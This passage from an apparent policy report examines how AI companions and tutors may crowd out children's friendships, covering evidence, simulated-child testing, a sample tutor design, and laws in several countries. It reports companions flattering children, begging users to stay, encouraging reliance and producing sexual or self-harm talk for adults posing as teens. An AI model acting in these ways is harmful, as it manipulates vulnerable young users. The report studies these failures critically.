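Schools that use AI tutors can set aside time for pupils to work together, and designers can help by building tasks that need two people. This constraint addresses step 2 and, if cooperative learning works as its trials suggest, also makes use of step 3. Olsen and colleagues' fractions tutor is the best test. Pupils who shared it learned about as much as those who worked alone, but the researchers didn't measure whether partners got on better with each other.

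Limiting how much help the tutor gives is a less certain way to get pupils to turn back to each other. Saha and colleagues cite a writing tool that gave step-by-step support instead of answers. Weaker pupils came to rely on it more, because they had too little class time to work through the long feedback. When a tutor withholds an answer, the pupil needs someone else to ask and enough time to do so.

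The costs are teachers' planning time and fewer exercises completed.

### Testing with children before release

Companies can find some failures without involving children. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan and collaborators posed as teenagers in conversations with Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and easily drew out inappropriate talk about sex, self-harm and violence (Stanford Medicine, 2025). But adults are imperfect stand-ins for young people. Saha and colleagues report that software trained to spot sexual risk did poorly on young people's real messages when its training conversations came from adults posing as minors.

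Shen and colleagues tested AI companions on simulated children. A language model played a child and talked to the companion for up to seven exchanges a day over 30 days. The simulated child had numerical traits, such as separation anxiety, which could rise or fall after each day's conversation. Another model scored the companion's replies from 0 to 4. The study tested six companion models across 24 kinds of risk and three levels of vulnerability, for a total of 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days.

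The companions scored about 2.9 with simulated children aged three to six and 3.2 with those aged seven to thirteen. With the younger group, they did worst at admitting that they might be wrong (2.24) and at making clear that they weren't alive (2.41). With the older group, they did worst at helping without doing the work for the child (2.47). Shen and colleagues scored steering users back towards other people as a separate risk only for young adults aged 19 to 29, and the companions did poorly at that too (2.06). All six models handled intimacy worse when the simulated teenager was moderately vulnerable than when the teenager was plainly in distress, probably because open distress triggers safeguards that hints of distress don't.

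Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, but their main measure doesn't establish this because it can fall by chance. It tracks the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1. Suppose a companion scores 4 on a random 80% of days and 3 on the others, with no decline over time. About 80% of its trials would start at 4, and a single 3 would then keep the average below 4 permanently. By day 30, the share would have fallen from 100% to about 20%. The real models' shares fell less, to between 38% and 56%. A month of testing is still worthwhile because it gives a steadier estimate than a single day.

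The age comparison is uncertain too. GPT-4o simulated the youngest children and the young adults, Qwen-Max the middle group, and Llama-4-Maverick the teenagers. Each group also talked to a different product persona, so differences between age groups could come from the models or personas rather than from age. The scores are more trustworthy, because they agreed well with those of three experts on 100 episodes (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). No real child took part, so the simulation can find replies that look harmful but can't show how children react to them.

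That requires testing with real children, in larger numbers than researchers have used so far. If 300 children try a toy and none has a particular problem, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of similar children would. *Synthetic companions, real risks*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men, goes further and proposes that companies show an emotionally adaptive companion supports young people's social development before releasing it widely. Such evidence could take a year to gather, and the model inside the product may change in the meantime. A sensible order would be simulation, then adults posing as children, then supervised sessions with children, with the first two repeated whenever the model changes.

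### Children with few other people to talk to

The strongest objection to several of these constraints is that they could take away some children's only support. Saha and colleagues found that some teenagers turned to companions because they were lonely, and removing the companion would leave them lonely. Linthicum and colleagues list reduced loneliness, low-stakes practice of social skills and a safe place to explore identity among the possible benefits, but regard the overall effect of companions as an open question.

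The evidence that companions help such users is weak. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that people who used Character.AI to meet social needs often felt lonelier. But people who feel worse may also confide more. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence that particular design features generally cause emotional harm.

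Because the evidence is uncertain in both directions, it is reasonable to require more proof for constraints that could do more harm to a lonely child. She loses nothing if a chatbot stops emailing her and begging her to stay, or if it asks what her friend might have been thinking, so companies could adopt those constraints now. A strict time limit might take away her only conversation of the evening. Common Sense Media's recommendation of no companions for anyone under 18 would end all her conversations with them, and she might talk to a general chatbot instead. These restrictions need stronger evidence, or at least a replacement for the companion. Radesky and colleagues advise doctors to help such teenagers find offline activities built around their interests.

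### The constraints compared

| Constraint | Step it addresses | Evidence | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims of friendship or feeling | 2 | Young people felt less close to a plainer chatbot | Tested for closeness to the AI; reminders have mixed results | Less comfort |
| Limits on session length | 1 and 2 | Locking a video player worked no better than letting it stop | Tested with videos, with little benefit | May cut off a child in distress or send her to another app |
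| No prompts to return | 1 and 2 | Features that prolong viewing work on children and adults | Inferred | Almost none for the child |
| Natural stopping points | 1 and 2 | Preschoolers stopped more easily without autoplay | Tested with videos, inferred for chatbots | Shorter sessions, so less revenue |
| Support for several children | 2 | Robots helped small groups to cooperate | Tested in short sessions | Harder speech recognition; recordings of other children |
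| Sending the child back to people | 2 | Expert opinion, and tests in which companions did the opposite | Proposed | Can feel like a dismissal; unsafe if home is the problem |
| Deserved disagreement | 4 | Flattered adults were less willing to make up | Inferred from adults | Lower user ratings; the AI may be wrong |
| Use in shared rooms | 2 | Advice from researchers who watched children with a toy | Proposed | Less privacy, especially for teenagers |
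| Protected group time | 2 | Pupils sharing a tutor learned about as much | Tested for learning, not for friendship | Teachers' planning time |
| Testing with children before release | All that the product affects | Small studies found failures that adults had missed or allowed | Proposed as a requirement | Delay, expense and some risk to the children |

### A reading tutor for two eight-year-olds

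Suppose a primary school wants an AI reading tutor for two eight-year-olds. The school schedules two 20-minute sessions a week in place of silent reading, so the tutor takes no time from group work.

For the first five minutes, Priya and Sam each practise difficult words alone on their own tablets, because research on maths tutors suggests that pupils learn routine steps well alone. Then Sam's tablet switches off and they share Priya's for 12 minutes. They read a story about a crow who hides some cheese and a fox who moves it. Priya reads a page about what the crow did while Sam looks away, then Sam reads a page about what the fox did. The tutor asks where the crow will look for the cheese. Neither child can answer from one page, so they have to tell each other what they read, as pupils do in a jigsaw lesson.

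Each child answers by pressing a coloured button, so the tutor doesn't need to recognise or record their voices. If their answers differ, it asks each child to find the sentence that persuaded them, and it marks the answer only when they agree. It doesn't praise careless guesses. If they agree on a wrong answer, it tells them so and asks them to reread the page.

Halfway through, Sam complains that Priya always gets the shorter page. The tutor asks them to agree on how to share the pages, then stays quiet. If they are still arguing after a minute or two, it suggests fetching their teacher. When Sam asks whether the tutor likes him, it answers that it is a reading program and can't like people, but can help him find out what happens to the fox. It will also play the crow if he asks.

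Later Sam types that nobody plays with him at break. The tutor replies that this sounds hard and that his teacher could help, and asks whether he would like her to know. It doesn't ask him to say more in front of Priya. If he presses yes, the tutor sends his teacher a short message. If he presses no, it tells nobody unless he has described something dangerous. The school has to accept that some children who need help will press no, or risk children learning not to tell the tutor anything.

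The session ends when the story does. For the last three minutes, the screen shows one question, whether the fox was a thief, and the children argue about it without the tutor. The tutor doesn't start another story, count consecutive days, or send anything to the children's homes. When Priya is ill, the tutor doesn't take her part, and Sam joins another pair or reads a paper book.

Before buying an AI tutor, a school could ask the company for a trial comparing pairs using the tutor, pairs sharing a paper book with the same questions, and pupils using the tutor alone. Observers would count how often the children spoke to each other, and pupils would take a reading test a few weeks later. If the pairs with the paper book talked as much and read as well as the pairs with the tutor, the school would do better to buy the book.

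## What laws and company policies require

Several of these constraints are already law, mostly in response to teenagers' suicides and to chatbots that discussed sex with children. Few of these laws were meant to protect time with friends, but a rule can still reduce displacement if it limits how long a child talks to an AI, stops the product from prompting her to return, or stops it from acting as her friend. A rule that covers only sexual or self-harm content would still let a child spend every evening with a chatbot.

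| Rule | Who must comply | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companies offering companion chatbots | January 2026 | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | The same companies, if they admit under-18s | Main duties in July 2027 | $15,000 per affected child |
| California SB 867 | Makers and sellers of toys for under-16s | 2027 to the end of 2030 | As for SB 243 |
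| New York's 2025 companion law | Companies offering AI companions | November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B | Companies offering conversational AI | January 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| New York's toy ban | Makers, distributors and sellers | February 2027, for five years | $15,000 a day per violation |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Companies offering chatbots | Not passed | $100,000, as introduced |
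| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including AI companions | March 2026 for companions | A$49.5 million |
| Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | September 2020, with a year to adapt | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | Services that imitate a human personality | Draft of December 2025 | Suspension of the service |

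### California

Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell her that she is talking to an AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It must also remind her to take a break at least every three hours if she keeps talking. Three hours is too long to help much, because even the heaviest user in the Aura phone records averaged slightly less than that per day.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Governor Gavin Newsom the same year. It would have kept children from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations with them, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Newsom vetoed it because he worried that such broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that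 the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that educational tools would have stayed legal.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does much more to address displacement. By default, under-18s will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's chatbots, with no push notifications and, with some exceptions, no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, flattering her excessively, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that she needs to return often. They must either determine users' ages or apply these protections to everyone.

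The case for switching off notifications is stronger than the case for the time limits.

SB 1119 also requires companies to assess risks to children before they release a new chatbot. But the law counts only physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. A company could therefore complete the assessment without finding out whether children would see less of their friends. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which may include the makers of many companion apps, don't need an independent audit before 2032.

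The law may also leave a gap between SB 243's special duties towards known minors, which it deletes, and their replacements, which start on 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed this year do, companies would have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break until July.

### New York

New York's first companion law requires companies to tell users that an AI companion isn't human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a hotline, according to WSKG (2025). The law covers adults as well as children, and it doesn't limit how much time they spend with companions.

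Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans twelve features, and a company may still offer minors a chatbot without them. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as a ban on companions for minors. The law covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, which includes general chatbots, but exempts narrow tools such as customer service.

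A chatbot may not tell a minor that it has a personal relationship with her, flatter her, make emotional appeals, or ask unprompted about her feelings. It may not use personal matters she shared in an earlier session, or encourage her to isolate herself or keep their conversations secret. Companies must check users' ages and can't rely only on a user's claim to be an adult.

One of the bans may go too far, because it covers any output suggesting that the AI is a fictional character that is alive or feels human emotions. The reading tutor described earlier could break this rule by playing the crow, even though Sam had asked it to. California bans only claims that the chatbot itself is sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion, which allows more pretending.

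The two new laws cover some of the constraints that the evidence supports, but neither makes companies support play or work with other children.

| Constraint | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| No claims of friendship or feeling | Bans claims of emotion or a special relationship | Bans claims of emotion or any personal relationship |
| Limits on session length | One hour a session, two hours a day | None |
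| No prompts to return | Notifications off by default | No specific rule |
| Natural stopping points | Chatbot may not discourage breaks | No specific rule |
| Support for several children | None | None |
| Sending the child back to people | Chatbot may not discourage her from taking health or safety concerns to suitable adults | Chatbot may not encourage isolation or secrecy |
| Deserved disagreement | Bans excessive flattery | Bans flattery and sycophancy |
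| Use in shared rooms | None | None |
| Protected group time | None | None |
| Testing with children before release | Only tests of whether families can find and use the safety settings, from 2028 | None |

### Bans on talking toys

Both states have also temporarily banned toys with chatbots. California's SB 867 covers physical products designed for play by children under 16, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November and that it takes effect 90 days later. Giella's *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) gives her stated reasons as inappropriate conversations, manipulation of children's feelings and threats to their privacy. She didn't mention play with other children.

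These bans could prevent any displacement the toys cause, but they would also block a toy that asks for a second player. California's definition of a chatbot may be easy to avoid because it covers only systems that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. A manufacturer could argue that a toy with no memory between conversations can't do this, even if a child talks to it all afternoon.

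### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors across the United States and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. Tech Times reported that it had not passed by June 2026, and in late October *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The House of Representatives approved a package of online child-safety measures in June. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

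Another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, comes closer to addressing functional displacement. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that Senator John Curtis introduced the bill partly because children rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship.

### Australia, Britain and China

Australia's codes require a companion service that can produce sexual material, or material that encourages self-harm, to check that users are adults before showing it to them. The codes don't stop a 12-year-old from talking for hours to a companion that produces neither.

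Britain's code is an older set of data-protection standards for online services, including connected toys. Its rule on nudges covers only designs that push children to hand over unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings, so it does not ban designs that push them to keep talking. The code's guidance on harmful uses of data is more useful against displacement. It advises services not to use a child's data to extend her session automatically, and to offer a choice to continue without suggesting that she will lose out by stopping. A companion that tells a child she will hurt it by leaving would fit badly with this advice. But the code has force only through data-protection law, so the regulator would have to tie the companion's pleading to its use of the child's data.

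China's 2025 draft rules address displacement most directly. They would bar companies from making the replacement of social interaction a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. A final version could differ. A ban on design goals is hard to enforce, because a company can say that it meant to entertain children and that any loss of friendships was unintended.

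### What companies have promised

Character.AI went further than any law then in force. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their use to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with its characters. The change addresses functional displacement, because teenagers can no longer confide in a character, but they could still spend just as long on the app.

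OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT under different rules. In September 2025, it let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. That December, it added principles for under-18s to its published rules for how its models should behave, including one on encouraging offline relationships. Few companies have committed to encouraging teenagers to spend time with other people, but the published principle doesn't show how the models respond to a lonely teenager. OpenAI also supported SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

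Meta said in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but keep its general assistant available. Companies can reverse policies like these at any time.

### Whether to ban companions or redesign them

The dispute is partly about what to do while the evidence is missing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledges that nobody knows the full effects of children turning to AI in place of human connection.

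The best argument for a ban is that children can't have the years between eight and twelve again. If AI companions do replace close friendships at that age, today's ten-year-olds will be adults before a long-term study can prove it. A regulator can also check whether a company admits children far more easily than whether its chatbot flatters them. Leaving the choice to parents wouldn't help a child whose classmates are busy with AI companions.

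The best argument for safer design over a ban is that banning companion apps would miss the general chatbots where most social use takes place, while banning every chatbot that can act as a friend would also take away homework help. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State says that even New York's limits on features would cut minors off from educational and general tools. Age checks may also require adults to hand over personal data. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. That approach would do little about displacement until it is documented.

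*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are helping to draft state chatbot laws while trying to exempt some of their main products. A design law that left out general chatbots would have the same gap as a narrow ban.

A temporary ban is easier to justify for toys than for teenagers' chatbots, because a four-year-old has other toys, while a lonely 15-year-old may have nobody else to talk to that evening. But the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* is right that a temporary ban only postpones the decision. SB 867 requires no research in the meantime, so lawmakers could know as little about these toys in 2031 as they do now.

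### Whether any rule has changed what children do

We found no study that measured whether any of these rules changed how much time children spend with each other. Most of the new laws haven't taken effect, but Character.AI's restriction is a year old, long enough to study whether the affected teenagers turned to their friends, ChatGPT or another companion app. SB 243 requires companies to report how many users they refer to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but those figures don't measure time spent with other children.

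The closest evidence comes from video games. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play became less common afterwards. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children alone. California's two-hour limit could still fail in a similar way if children borrow an adult's account or switch to another company's chatbot.
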